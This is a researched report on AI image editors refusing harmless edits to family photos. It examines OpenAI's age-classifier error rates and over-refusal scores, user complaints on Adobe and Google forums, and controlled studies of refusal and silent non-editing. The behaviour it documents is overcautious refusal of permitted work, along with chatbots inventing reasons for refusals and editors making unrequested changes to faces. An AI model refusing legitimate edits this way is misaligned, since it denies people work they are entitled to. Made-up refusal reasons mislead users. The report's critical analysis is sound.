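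Cautious tuning alone probably can't explain a jump from 2.6% to 20% or more. Lowering the threshold on the Sora classifier should also have caught more of the real children on a comparable set of images, but recall fell slightly, from 97.9% to 97%. Either the March 2025 test contained faces whose ages were harder to judge, or the newer classifier was worse at telling adults from teenagers. The first explanation seems more likely, since OpenAI had little reason to replace a good classifier with a poor one. The error rate for ordinary photos of adults was therefore probably well below one in five, though OpenAI never published it.

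Both classifiers had a precision of about 80%, but that figure doesn't show that their errors affected different people. The Sora classifier gave 366 wrong "child" labels, of which 323 went to fictitious children, such as cartoons and sketches, which OpenAI meant to allow, and 36 went to realistic adults. In the later test, most of the wrong labels went to real adults. These tests suggest that the greater risk of a wrong label shifted from people animating drawings of children with the 2024 version to people retouching selfies with the 2025 version.

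Error rates for group photos could be higher than either test suggests. If a classifier judged eight adults at a family reunion separately, with a 2.6% chance of mistaking each for a child, it would flag the photo about 19% of the time (1 − 0.974⁸). OpenAI's classifier looked at the image as a whole, so its mistakes may not add up like this. Still, when one child is enough to flag a photo, each additional face is another chance for a mistake. OpenAI didn't report results by the number of people in the picture.

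OpenAI didn't report the age classifier's errors by race either. In the Sora card, it acknowledged that age-prediction models may systematically underestimate the ages of people from some racial groups. A model with that bias would refuse photos of adults from those groups more often. The March 2025 addendum contains several tables on the race and skin tone of people in newly generated pictures, but none on the people in uploaded photos whose age the classifier got wrong. There are also no separate figures for faded or damaged prints, which matter most for restoration.

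### When a refusal doesn't count

OpenAI's over-refusal score covers only requests that its policies allow, so a block under the ban on children's photos couldn't lower the score. Refusing to repair the beach photo counted as correct, no matter how harmless the repair was.

In the example of 1,000 harmless edits, OpenAI would look only at the 800 photos of adults. The editor refused 162 to 179 of those, so the score would be between 0.78 and 0.80. The 194 refused photos of children would not affect the score. A family that uploaded all 1,000 photos would find that the editor had refused 36% to 37% of its requests.

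The score can also change when the policy changes but the software does not. If OpenAI lifted the ban in its written policy but left the classifier on, the 194 blocks would become over-refusals and the score would fall to about 0.63 or 0.64. A stricter policy has the opposite effect. If OpenAI had brought back its 2022 ban on faces, the sample would contain no permitted edits, so none of the editor's refusals would count as over-refusals, even if it refused every photo.

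This is a sensible way for engineers to measure whether the filters follow the policy, but it can't show whether the policy is too broad. Measuring that would require collecting edits that people outside the policy team judged harmless and counting every refusal, including those the policy calls for.

OpenAI published the score again six months later for its second video model. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which a version of the model built to comply with requests made videos from thousands of adversarial prompts. OpenAI then checked whether the safety system let harmless results through. The share of harmless results it passed ranged from 94.60% for self-harm to 99.11% for extremism and hate. For adult nudity or sexual content involving a real person's likeness, it passed 97.60% of harmless results and blocked 98.40% of unsafe ones.

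Those scores are good, but Sora 2's rules at launch excluded most family photos. The rules restricted uploads that showed a photorealistic person and blocked videos of real people other than users who had consented through the "cameo" feature. Under these rules, refusing to animate a wedding photo was usually correct. When an upload or cameo seemed to show a minor, OpenAI applied tighter thresholds to videos made from it, but it gave no separate over-refusal score for those videos.

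### OpenAI's system cards of 2026

OpenAI's two image system cards from 2026 report how well the safeguards stop forbidden pictures, tested with prompts that OpenAI wrote to elicit such pictures. Neither card includes a score for over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests.

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, reports that the company retrained its safety reasoning model, partly in response to feedback, and expanded its monitoring. OpenAI also moved from matching pictures to a list of forbidden categories towards judging whether an output would be harmful. This last change could help families a good deal, since a harmless photo of a child in a swimsuit may resemble a forbidden category. But the company didn't report whether refusals of harmless requests fell.

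For its main test, OpenAI generated pictures from the adversarial prompts, had an automated grader judge each one ten times, and took the consensus. It then measured how many of the forbidden pictures its checks would have caught. It tested the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons and can use tools before generating a picture.

| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
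|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of those, caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Of those, caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Of those, caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Of those, missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Share of all pictures with a safe outcome | 99.1% | 99.2% |

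Thinking mode produced far fewer forbidden pictures because OpenAI had trained it to turn a harmful request into a safe picture instead of following the request literally. The checks missed a larger share of the forbidden pictures it did produce, perhaps because the obvious ones were already gone. These two effects nearly cancelled out, so both modes had about 99% safe outcomes.

This technique might reduce refusals, since an editor that can produce a safe image from a doubtful request has less need to block it. It could also make unwanted changes. A parent might ask the editor to remove scratches from a photo and find that it has also changed the swimsuits to T-shirts. The editor wouldn't have refused and the picture would be safe, so neither an over-refusal score nor a safety score would reflect the problem.

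A 99% safe-outcome rate also doesn't show how many harmless pictures the checks would have blocked. OpenAI counts an outcome as safe if the picture was acceptable or if a check caught it, so a system that blocked everything would score 100%. In standard mode, the grader found nothing wrong with 2,427 of the 3,112 pictures. OpenAI could have counted false positives by running the same checks on those, but it published results only for the other 685. The card mentions precision once, for the monitor that looks for biological-weapons information, and gives no number.

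The September card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 introduced the combined check of photo and instruction. OpenAI didn't report separate results for it, so its effect on harmless edits is unknown.

OpenAI tested two versions of the new model, Sunburst and Flare, against Images 2.0 on the same adversarial prompts. Sunburst showed an unsafe picture for 1.09% of the prompts and Flare for 1.41%, compared with 1.64% for the older model. These differences weren't statistically significant. In April, the standard mode of Images 2.0 had let through unsafe pictures at a rate of about 0.9%. OpenAI probably used different prompts then, since the older model's rate nearly doubled, so the two sets of results don't form a trend.

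The new versions blocked less, which is a more hopeful sign for users. The share of prompts blocked fell from 23.1% with Images 2.0 to 21.9% with Sunburst and 19.2% with Flare, while the share that produced a safe picture rose. These changes were statistically significant. Sunburst still blocked 89.1% of the prompts for sexual content, though, and produced safe pictures for only 10.4%. OpenAI designed all of these prompts to cause trouble, so it wanted a high rate of blocking.

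OpenAI labels some results "unsafe generation blocked", but defines them as adversarial prompts that its moderation stopped before showing a picture. Some of those prompts might have led to an acceptable picture if let through, so the results don't show how many of the blocked pictures would have been unsafe. OpenAI also listed no separate category for children, and neither card gives results for the extra evaluations involving minors.

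OpenAI hasn't explained why these cards no longer include an over-refusal score. It may well still calculate one internally, since it had the method in 2025. The best public over-refusal figures for its image editing are more than a year and a half old and describe a different model.

### Google's model cards

Google publishes detailed measurements of its image editors' quality but describes their safety in words. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), a model card from June, rates the model and several competitors on ten kinds of editing, including changes to characters and pictures with several people. Human raters compared results side by side, and Google converted their preferences into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The card gives a margin of error for each rating but no refusal rate.

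The card doesn't explain how a refusal would affect the rating, either. If the raters only saw finished pictures, an editor could refuse half of all family portraits and still rank first based on the other half. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) follow the same pattern. The latter covers Nano Banana 2, which Google replaced in the Gemini app with Nano Banana 2.1 in October 2026. According to Clubic's *Google lance Nano Banana 2.1*, Google rates the new version higher for keeping several characters consistent, at 1,106 points against 978. That should help people edit group photos, but only when the system accepts them.

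All three of these Google cards contain a sentence about refining automated evaluations "to reduce false positives and negatives". As written, the sentence refers to mistakes in Google's tests, such as a grader marking a harmless answer as harmful, rather than to wrongful refusals. Better tests might lead to better filters, but the sentence includes no false-positive rate for the filters that families encounter.

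Google does test its text models for wrongful refusals. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* includes an automated measure of "unjustified refusals", meaning how well the model responds to borderline prompts while remaining safe. Google built Nano Banana 2 on Gemini 3 Flash. Google DeepMind's newer *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* describes that text model's unjustified refusals as low.

Those results don't transfer easily to photo editing. Google reports them as percentage changes from an older model, so readers can't work out how often the new model refuses without knowing the older model's rate. An image editor also has filters on the uploaded photo and the finished picture, which a test of text answers doesn't check. Google could adapt the test by giving the editor a few thousand harmless family photos with ordinary instructions and counting how many come back unedited.

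## What users report

No company has published how often its image editor refuses harmless edits to family photos, so the closest evidence is user complaints. A post that includes the request and the error message is decent proof that a refusal occurred. Such posts can't show how common refusals are, because people rarely post about edits that worked. They rarely establish the cause either, since users know only what appeared on their screens.

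Many of the detailed complaints concern Adobe and Google. Both run busy public forums where staff and volunteers answer questions, which may explain the number of complaints better than any difference in how strict their editors are.

### Restoring and recolouring old photos

In the Google developer forum thread *2.5 Flash Model blocking images based on content being prohibited*, DrewB reported that Gemini wouldn't process photographed receipts if a hand or finger was visible. Another user in the thread said Gemini sometimes refused to edit old family photos when given short instructions such as "colourise this photo" and "restore this photo", often enough to be very annoying. The same user could still turn the relatives into characters in the style of *The Simpsons*.

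If the software accepted a photo for a cartoon, the problem was more likely in producing a realistic picture of a real person than in the upload. But the user didn't say whether the cartoons came from the same photos that failed as restorations, or whether a refused photo ever worked on a second try. The post is undated, quotes no error message and got no reply. DrewB did get a reply about the receipts, from someone who tried one and couldn't reproduce the fault.

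In spring 2025 a user on OpenAI's developer forum described a test in which they uploaded a black-and-white picture and typed "Colorize this photo". The system rejected the request every time. An AI generator had made the picture, so it contained no real person to protect. The software may have been unable to detect this, since OpenAI's age classifier sorted uploads by whether the people in them looked photorealistic.

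The same user inferred a rule from many attempts, mostly in ChatGPT. People invented from a text prompt could wear bikinis or kiss, but people in an uploaded photo had to be almost fully clothed, whatever the requested change. Removing a stranger from the background of a holiday photo could therefore fail because someone's shins were bare. Adding "modesty tights" to a costume request often got it through. The user's explanation was roughly that an output check judges the amount of skin in the finished picture, which would fit these results.

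Another forum member dismissed the account as speculation and suggested instead that OpenAI blocks near-copies of photos because it doesn't want people sharing proof that the generator redraws faces. OpenAI confirmed neither explanation. The original poster also believed that edits had worked until an update on 1 April 2025. OpenAI had published its ban on edits to children's photos a week earlier, so if the date is right, something other than that rule had changed.

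Users of Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, reported broader trouble in *Frustration with "content is not permitted" errors in Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental*. One user couldn't edit any family pictures. Another wanted illustrations for a children's book and asked for the members of a family one at a time, seen from behind. Gemini drew the mother, father and aunt but refused to draw the child. Although these requests were for illustrations rather than photo edits, they come close to a controlled comparison. The refusal also fits Google Cloud's account of stricter filtering when this model's output showed a minor.

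Users can easily mistake the cause of a refusal. In *Zero-Tolerance Policy on Photos Causes Silent Failure and Customer Churn*, Cheche, a paying Gemini subscriber, asked for colour correction and a new background on a personal photo in which the face was partly hidden. Gemini blocked the edit without giving a reason, and Cheche took this as confirmation of an overly rigid policy on altering people's identities. After a respondent asked for the exact steps and prompts, Cheche reported that photo editing had started working within 48 hours and attributed the problem to an update, so a policy may not have caused the refusal.

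Other users get a picture back, but it isn't a proper restoration. The user who started *Photoshop AI* (2026) had restored old photos without trouble one week in August. The next week, similar work produced a green box, dirty machine parts and a made-up face. PetaPixel's *ON1 Restore AI Turns Old Family Photos into Grotesque Nightmare Fuel* (2026) reviewed 73 sample results from the software company ON1. One of the pictures PetaPixel printed shows a couple holding a baby girl, so ON1's tool evidently accepts at least some photos of children. PetaPixel objected that the tool redrew faces, adding hair and makeup. Some families would find that worse than a refusal, since the person in the finished picture no longer quite looks like their relative.

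### Retouching faces, skin and clothes

On 31 December 2025, sswitze1 reported that Firefly had blocked many requests to edit different family portraits, including smoothing a wrinkled shirt and straightening an uneven necklace or shirt. Google's Nano Banana made the edits. One respondent blamed children in the photo, but sswitze1's post hadn't mentioned any, so the respondent may have been giving the usual explanation without knowing whether it applied.

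Photoshop's Generative Fill, which replaces a selected part of a picture with new material, attracts similar complaints about photos of adults. In the first post of *Generative Fill Guidelines and Censoring* (2023), a user wanted to give relatives new shirts in old family pictures. Photoshop wouldn't replace a woman's low-cut top or a man's tank top, and displayed a notice about violating the guidelines. When the user then opened a blank document and asked for a girl in a bikini walking on a beach, Photoshop generated the image.

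Photoshop would generate an invented woman in a bikini but refused to give a user's relative a new shirt. The user on OpenAI's forum had noticed that another company's product also treated invented people more leniently than uploaded ones. Separate reports about two companies are more persuasive than many complaints about one, and these are consistent with OpenAI's stricter thresholds for uploads in Sora.

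Later posts in the Photoshop thread describe smaller edits. In March 2025 a user couldn't remove some chest hair from a photo of a man. A month later MatrDatr, who was tidying up photos for product reviews, wrote that the word "skin" almost always caused a refusal, and that "lips", "hair" and "nose" could too. The thread also includes a February 2025 complaint that the tool blocked family holiday photos if someone was in a swimsuit.

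Volunteers on the forum defended Adobe. One argued that the company wasn't censoring anybody's photos, only declining to make new material from some of them. The volunteer added that a user extending a background could first cover the area causing the refusal, which would take about a minute. JuanTrujillo, a photographer, answered that a minute per image adds up over hundreds of images, and that sometimes the request was only for a patch of sky. The workaround also fails when the edit is in the area that has to be covered, as when someone is repairing a scratch across a swimsuit.

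Adobe's staff sometimes come close to conceding a mistake. In *Generative AI Restrictions on Portraits in Lightroom/Photoshop iPad* (February 2026), LB Photography xoxo described portraits of a model with bare shoulders, draped in a sheet. Adobe's software wouldn't extend her hair or add a vase of flowers to the background. Sameer K, an Adobe community manager, replied that users can't adjust the filter, and pointed to ways to avoid "false positives". That term suggests that Adobe's rules allow the edits and its software was wrong to block them.

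The same filters can also block edits to selfies. In *Photoshop Now Censors Your Art as You Edit*, hubie (June 2026) relayed the case of a content creator called Alsoashley, who was blocked while editing a photo of herself in a bikini. It isn't clear from the item what edit she wanted to make.

In early 2026, several people complained that Google had tightened its filters. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a user in the lingerie and sleepwear trade asked Google to restore the settings from before 20 January. Others in the thread agreed that the editor had become much stricter. A swimwear designer reported that it refused an image of a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle, and another user reported that it blocked pictures it had made earlier because it mistook the people in them for celebrities.

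The date is one user's impression, and Google didn't confirm a change. The same user had opened the earlier thread, *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, so the two threads aren't fully independent. Someone replying in that earlier thread guessed that Google was reacting to the scandal over Grok's images. Most of the complaints are about fashion pictures, including some made from text alone, so they can't show whether restoring a family photo became harder that January.

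### Animating a photo

Complaints about animating family photos are the easiest to follow because Adobe's forum merged dozens of them into one thread, *P: Not sure why my images "violate guidelines"*. The thread began in February 2025 with two rejected pictures, one of a man and his mother and one of a family walking in the woods. Users nearly always got a message that the reference image "doesn't meet our User Guidelines". In September 2025 a parent asked why a son's picture had failed, and in an earlier copy of the thread that parent's account has the label "Adobe Employee". In May 2026 another parent wrote in Spanish that there was nothing wrong with a boy playing football in a park. An Adobe community manager pointed this parent to the notice about the two partner models that accept pictures of children.

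Those parents ran into Adobe's rule on children in videos. It is less clear whether the rule explains what happened to Prachi_Jiwnani0081, who tried to animate "a picture of myself" in November 2025. Firefly made a wide video from it but refused to make a tall one. Sam, answering for the forum, replied that the attached image seemed to show a child and that Firefly won't use such images. If that was the reason, Firefly should have refused the wide video too. Sam didn't ask the user's age, so the user could have been a young-looking adult mistaken for a child or a teenager correctly identified as a minor.

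Other cases include a rough experiment. In April 2025 a user who signed as Diego protested that a rejected picture clearly showed a grown woman. The volunteer droopydog500 made her look older, and Firefly then produced the video. A month earlier, MortimerCat (2025) reported in *Image not meeting guidelines on a definitely suitable image* that Firefly had refused to animate a colourised 1920s photograph of a great-grandmother, placed in a modern picture of the house where she had lived. Droopydog500 suspected the child filter and changed the woman's hair to grey, and Firefly accepted the image.

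Seeing a refusal disappear after changing a person's apparent age is much better evidence of the cause than an error message. The evidence would be stronger still if droopydog500 had first resubmitted the originals several times, since Firefly might have accepted them on another attempt. OpenAI's own tests found that a classifier labelled many adults as children, so a similar mistake at Adobe would not be surprising.

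Michael_Epstein had similar trouble with Google's Veo. In *Safety protocols prevent the use of children*, he reports that he couldn't make videos with pictures of his grandchildren. To avoid the problem, he tried an AI-generated picture of a ten-year-old boy and asked for a video of the boy cycling in a park with his grandfather. The error appeared when the video was done, which suggests that the output check blocked it. Forum respondents asked twice for more details but didn't offer a solution.

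Veo can be inconsistent with adults too. In *Google Veo 3.1*, a business subscriber made one promotional video from photos of themselves, then got a warning on the second that the generation "might violate our policies". Rewording the prompt, leaving out speech and deleting the browser history didn't help. Since the first video worked, neither the account nor the use of the subscriber's photos always caused a refusal.

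### Edits that went through

In the best counter-example, *Content policy clarification*, Julie asked Google's gemini-3-pro-image model for comic-book and pop-art versions of photos of her own children, and all 24 requests succeeded. She was planning a French business that would turn parents' photos of their children into framed superhero pictures. She was told on Google's forum that such a service generally complies with company policy, as long as customers hold the rights to their photos, but that Google doesn't issue documented approvals for individual uses.

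Julie's 24 successes show that Google had no blanket block on children's photos in that model when she ran the test, but they don't rule out a fair number of refusals. If the model refused one such request in ten at random, it would complete 24 in a row about 8% of the time (0.9²⁴). Her photos also came from one family, and she wanted drawings, not realistic pictures. Her results are compatible with those of the person who could make Simpsons-style pictures of relatives but couldn't reliably restore photos of them.

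In Tom's Guide's article *I tried Google Photos’ new ‘Help me edit’ tool on iPhone*, a journalist asked Google Photos to put shoes on her four-year-old and to move her son from a Walmart to a beach, and both edits worked. The shoe edit suggests that Google had dropped or relaxed Magic Editor's rule against changing parts of people for this newer tool. The journalist published only five tests. She mentioned that some requests needed rephrasing, but not whether the tool had refused or misunderstood them.

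TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new AI image capabilities are genuinely amazing* reports successful background changes when OpenAI launched its image editor in ChatGPT. The tester moved a family from a beach to an urban park. But ChatGPT had generated the family, so the test reveals little about how the editor handles photos of real children, which OpenAI had just barred it from editing.

Users can also have complaints about edits the AI accepts, which a count of refusals would miss. In Marie Claire UK's *AI Edited My Face Without Asking*, a writer's boyfriend uploaded a photo of her to an AI platform and asked it to add a dalmatian. It added the dog, but also gave her a bigger smile, straighter teeth, smoother skin and higher cheekbones.

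### A study of complaints on Reddit

Forum threads are a haphazard sample because people collecting them tend to notice the most striking ones. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) were more systematic in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*. They read the moderation policies of 14 AI products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Firefly, and then analysed what Reddit users wrote about six: ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft Copilot's image generator, Gemini, Midjourney and Perplexity AI.

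For the Reddit part of the study, the researchers searched seven forums in October 2024 for words such as "censor", "ban", "filter" and "refuse", and found 5,185 posts. Three researchers read them and kept the 1,123 that discussed moderation in general or described an experience of it during creative work. They drew a random sample of 130 of these posts, which had 3,839 comments. They used 30 of the posts to develop a list of themes, then applied it to all 130, with at least two people coding each post. New themes stopped appearing about halfway through, so they didn't enlarge the sample.

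The coders settled disagreements by discussion and didn't calculate how often they had agreed beforehand. That is common in this kind of qualitative work, but it leaves readers without a measure of how much the results depend on the coders' judgement.

| What users reported | Products, out of six | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation stopped malicious requests | 6 | Pornography, scams and hate speech |
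| Moderation blocked harmless requests | 5 | A portrait request that used the word "headshot" |
| Similar requests got different results | 5 | A wedding of Batman and Catwoman failed, while one of Nightwing and Starfire worked |
| Moderation ignored the creative context | 6 | Violence in fantasy and horror stories |
| Explanations were missing or confusing | 5 | ChatGPT couldn't explain why it had blocked a sketch of a fox |
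| Written rules were unclear | 3 | Midjourney's guidance on bare chests |
| Appeals worked badly | 3 | Five months to recover an account |

The middle column counts products that drew the complaint from at least some users. It doesn't show that five-sixths of users had the problem, or that the problem was equally bad in every product that drew the complaint. The sample can't be used to estimate a refusal rate, because the search terms selected people who were already discussing moderation. It also covers the products unevenly, with many posts about ChatGPT but only seven relevant ones about Perplexity AI.

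Gao and colleagues studied creative tasks such as writing stories and drawing pictures, not photo edits, and collected the posts five months before OpenAI built its new image generator into ChatGPT. Still, some of their findings come close to what families describe. Users reported that requests for pictures of children could be wrongly flagged as child abuse. The inconsistency matches Firefly's handling of the wide and tall videos. The researchers attributed the inconsistency partly to randomness in the generators' output.

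The study also found that users of all six products shared examples of moderation stopping clearly malicious requests, and some users of three of the products said they appreciated it. One was glad that tools that could make fake pictures of people weren't available when they were a teenager.

### Credits, explanations and appeals

Refusals can cost developers money. The user on OpenAI's forum reported that developers paid nothing if the first check stopped a request, but paid in full once it reached the image generator, even if a later check blocked the picture. According to the post, one refused holiday photo cost 37 cents. That is trivial for one picture, but a small restoration business might retry hundreds and have to decide whether to charge its customers for the refusals.

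Adobe's customers describe the same problem in terms of credits, the allowance Firefly uses to generate material. In October 2025, a children's book illustrator in the long Adobe thread used all their credits on several attempts to animate a drawing before learning that Firefly wouldn't animate children. The illustrator asked for a refund, and the thread contains no answer. If the error message had stated Adobe's rule, the illustrator could have stopped after the first attempt.

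When an editor refuses without giving a reason, users guess at one. In *User guidelines AI needs a big tweak* (2026), KeenEyeD reports that Firefly wouldn't animate a storybook picture about fire safety. Adobe's volunteers cited the rule on children in videos. KeenEyeD then tried a later picture from the same story, which also showed children but with the fire nearly out, and Firefly animated it. KeenEyeD concluded that the combination of children and fire had caused the block. That would explain both results, but so would a child detector that sometimes misses cartoon children. When droopydog500, a volunteer, wrote a longer explanation of why companies restrict children's pictures, the forum's filter flagged it as sexual content, and droopydog500 had to disguise several words to post it.

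Asking the chatbot for a reason may only add to the confusion. Gao and colleagues found users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini who had asked and received nonsensical explanations. One pointed out that ChatGPT has no information about why a filter stopped a picture and will make up a reason from the prompt. TechRadar's tester may have run into the same problem. ChatGPT refused to put a few lines of poetry on a coffee mug, claiming that the guidelines didn't allow realistic, readable text on a physical object, yet it wrote "Stop making sense" on a blackboard. A parent who asks why a chatbot refused to edit a beach photo could get an equally confident and useless answer.

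Few users have a way to challenge a single refusal. Only five of the 14 products that Gao and colleagues examined clearly described an appeal outside the legal process, and most of those appeals dealt with restricted accounts, not blocked pictures. Just three invited feedback from users who thought the software had wrongly blocked something. A Midjourney user who tried to appeal got another automated message, which said the AI moderator had flagged the prompt as probably breaking the rules.

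Paying for a product doesn't necessarily help users resolve a refusal. The Google customer in *Blocked from Paid Video Feature (Veo/Imagen) due to Allowlist Error 17301594* had a $19.99 monthly subscription and knew from the code that the refusal involved the child category. Gemini's support staff couldn't change a setting in Google's cloud service, and the customer's free cloud support plan didn't allow technical tickets. Others in the thread reported the same code, including one who had already chosen the setting that permits people of all ages. That user may still have been refused because Google hadn't approved the project.

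A Turkish children's service did ask for that approval, in *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 person generation (image-to-video)*. Parents upload a photo of their child and approve a storybook character the service makes from it. When the service tried to make videos, Veo returned the child code. Julie's similar pictures had gone through on Google's still-image model, so the move to video seems to have caused the refusal, as it did at Adobe.

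### Closed accounts

Some people have lost their accounts over innocent photos of children, which is far worse than having one edit refused. The best-known case predates today's image editors. *The New York Times* reported in 2022 that Google had closed a father's account after flagging his medical photos of his child as CSAM. Android Authority still cites the case as a warning to people who keep everything with one company.

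PiunikaWeb (2026) described a surge of similar reports in February, with dozens of Google Photos users locked out over what appeared to be harmless family pictures. One was a freelancer who had backed up 6,000 photos of a niece and nephews to a second account. The NZ Herald reported another case, in which a mother lost access after her seven-year-old sons, who thought bottoms were funny, uploaded a video. She wrote in her appeal that the closure was harming her financially.

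Google reviews appeals over child sexual abuse and exploitation at most twice, and a human reviewer re-evaluates the second. Users must let the company examine their account data, and Google restores the account if the appeal succeeds. Google warns in *Your account is disabled* that people may be unable to download their data after a closure for this kind of violation. A family that had scanned its old prints into Google Photos and thrown away the originals could lose the photos altogether.

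These people lost their accounts because Google's scanning flagged pictures they had stored or uploaded, not because they asked an image editor to repair a photo. An image editor could create the same risk, since OpenAI also screens uploads for CSAM and, according to the policy that Gao and colleagues quote, reports apparent cases to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. But evidence is lacking that a harmless family edit has led to an account closure.

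Claims about AI products and closed accounts are also hard to verify. In 2026 a family alleged that everyone in their household had lost their Google accounts after a teenager had a sexual conversation with Gemini. Google answered that its bans don't work that way and that it had found no recent bans fitting the description, according to Android Authority's *Google questions family's X-rated Gemini account-ban story* (2026). In *Manual Review Request*, a ChatGPT subscriber in South Korea disputed a child-safety ban from July 2026, saying they had mainly used the account to study for a national licensing exam, with medical material. Such material could plausibly set off a filter by accident, but outsiders can't check the account's history, and the user doesn't mention a family photo.

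The closest reports involve OpenAI's DALL-E. One Reddit user in the study by Gao and colleagues lost an OpenAI account because of DALL-E's moderation and needed five months to get it back. Another, who was trying to edit an image, worried that every refusal counted towards a hidden limit, after which OpenAI would close the account. A third received so many warnings over harmless requests that they became afraid to try new ideas and eventually stopped using DALL-E.

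## What controlled tests show

In a controlled test, researchers choose the requests in advance and count every outcome, including successful edits, so they avoid the main weakness of forum complaints. Most research on over-refusal, including *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and *SafeEditor* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), covers pictures made from text prompts, with no uploaded photo. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used uploaded portraits, but in editors without a company's filters. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* comes closest to what families encounter because it counts how often commercial editors refuse harmless edits to uploaded pictures.

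### Harmless edits to uploaded pictures

*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* pairs each of 660 images with nine instructions. Half the images are safe and half unsafe, spread over 11 kinds of risk such as violence and sexual content. Three instructions ask for ordinary improvements, such as cropping, three ask the editor to hide or blur anything sensitive, and three ask for something harmful. The researchers sent all 5,940 combinations to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen editor.

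The headline over-refusal scores were 14.0% for Gemini and 11.5% for OpenAI's model, but these include requests to blur unsafe images. Gemini blocked 10.6% of requests for ordinary improvements to safe images, and OpenAI's model blocked 6.8%. All of these blocks were refusals, because the researchers reran requests that hit technical errors until no errors remained for these two systems.

Even the lower figures probably overstate the problem for a typical photo, because the safe images came from the same 11 risk categories, and a safe picture from the "violence" category may still have a violent theme. The researchers added 200 everyday photos from an existing image-editing collection and tried the same instructions. Of the 1,200 harmless requests, Gemini refused 3.6% and OpenAI's model 0.7%. The matching rates for the safe pictures with risky themes work out at 10.9% and 7.0%. A picture's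 theme alone seems to have tripled Gemini's refusal rate and raised OpenAI's tenfold.

The best available figures for harmless edits to uploaded photos show fairly low refusal rates. At those rates, a family that submitted 1,000 scanned prints would have between 7 and 36 refused. But a family album probably contains more faces, children and swimsuits than a general photo collection, and the researchers didn't report results by age. They also used developer access rather than the consumer apps.

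The instruction affected refusals more than the image did. Both systems refused more than 80% of harmful instructions even when the image was safe, but less than a quarter of ordinary improvements when the image was unsafe. That should help a parent who types "remove the scratches". Sexual content was the exception. Across all nine instructions, OpenAI's model allowed 60.4% of requests on safe images in that category and 14.8% on unsafe ones, and Gemini showed a similar gap. The systems are therefore more likely to wrongly refuse a harmless edit to a photo of children in swimsuits than to a photo of the same children in coats.

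A test of the same two models with different instructions reversed which one refused more. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, uploaded 1,002 AI-generated faces and asked the models to make the person look, for example, Hispanic and gay. OpenAI's model refused between 17% and 30% of these requests, depending on which collection the face came from. Gemini refused at most about 0.1%. These aren't ordinary retouching requests, and a company could reasonably refuse them, but the results show that neither editor is stricter for every kind of request.

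Datta and colleagues also sent each request five times. OpenAI's model sometimes refused a request but carried it out on another try, while Gemini was more consistent. The published rates count requests that had still failed after five tries, so someone who tried only once would have met more refusals from OpenAI's model. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* describes repeat runs only for technical errors, so its 0.7% refusal rate for OpenAI's model could mean that the model always refuses a few photos or that it occasionally refuses any photo. The difference matters a lot to someone who wants to edit one particular photo.

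*How far have we gone in Generative Image Restoration?* (Yin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 tools, including Google's Nano Banana, on 354 degraded images, some of which showed faces, crowds or hands. To assess quality, 56 people rated the results for detail, sharpness, correctness and overall acceptability. The study reports 7,080 restored images, which is 20 times 354, so Nano Banana apparently returned a picture every time.

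If the model refused none of the 354 images on the first attempt, its true refusal rate on such images is probably below 1%. When something never happens in n independent trials, 3/n is a rough upper limit for its rate, and 3/354 is 0.8%. However, the researchers may have retried refused images, and many of the pictures showed buildings, food or text instead of people. The result is consistent with a forum user's report that Gemini refused old family photos only sometimes.

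### Pictures that come back without the edit

An editor can also return a picture that ignores the request, and a count of refusals would record this as a success. Seo and colleagues call such failures "soft erasure". In their example, the editor was told to portray a person as a wheelchair user injured in a civil conflict, and it returned the picture with no visible change.

The researchers chose 84 portraits from a public collection of faces, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands from the twenties to over 70. They wrote ten instructions that asked for an occupation, such as chief executive or cleaner, and ten that asked for a sensitive attribute, such as disability, old age or poverty. They applied every instruction to every portrait in three open-weight editors, whose trained models anyone can download, and got 5,040 pictures.

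Two AI models scored each picture from 1 to 5 on how fully it carried out the instruction, and a score of 2 or less counted as soft erasure. To check the AI judges, the researchers asked people to score 500 of the same pictures, with three raters for each. The people consistently gave lower scores than the models.

| Editor | Average edit success, AI judges | Average edit success, human raters |
|---|---|---|
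| FLUX.2-dev | 4.63 | 3.86 |
| Step1X-Edit | 3.90 | 2.97 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 4.60 | 4.12 |

The AI judges therefore probably missed some soft erasure. Anyone who tests editors cheaply by having another model grade the results may miss it too.

The wheelchair example is ambiguous because the instruction also asked for a depiction "centered on the face", and a tight portrait leaves little room for a wheelchair. These editors ran without a commercial product's filters, so soft erasure here more likely reflects a lack of skill than a safety decision. The study also included no children. It shows that an editor can fail silently, but not that ChatGPT or Firefly silently drops requests for safety reasons.

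The editors also changed the portraits in ways nobody had asked for. The AI judges saw lighter skin in 62% to 71% of the pictures, depending on the editor. The rate was 72% to 75% for portraits of Black and Indian people and 44% for White people. Human raters saw much less lightening, averaging about 3.2 on a scale where 3 means no change, compared with 3.5 to 3.6 for the AI judges. Their ratings still differed significantly by the race of the person pictured. Describing the person's features in the instruction reduced unwanted changes of race in FLUX.2-dev, but the editor then carried out the requested edit less fully.

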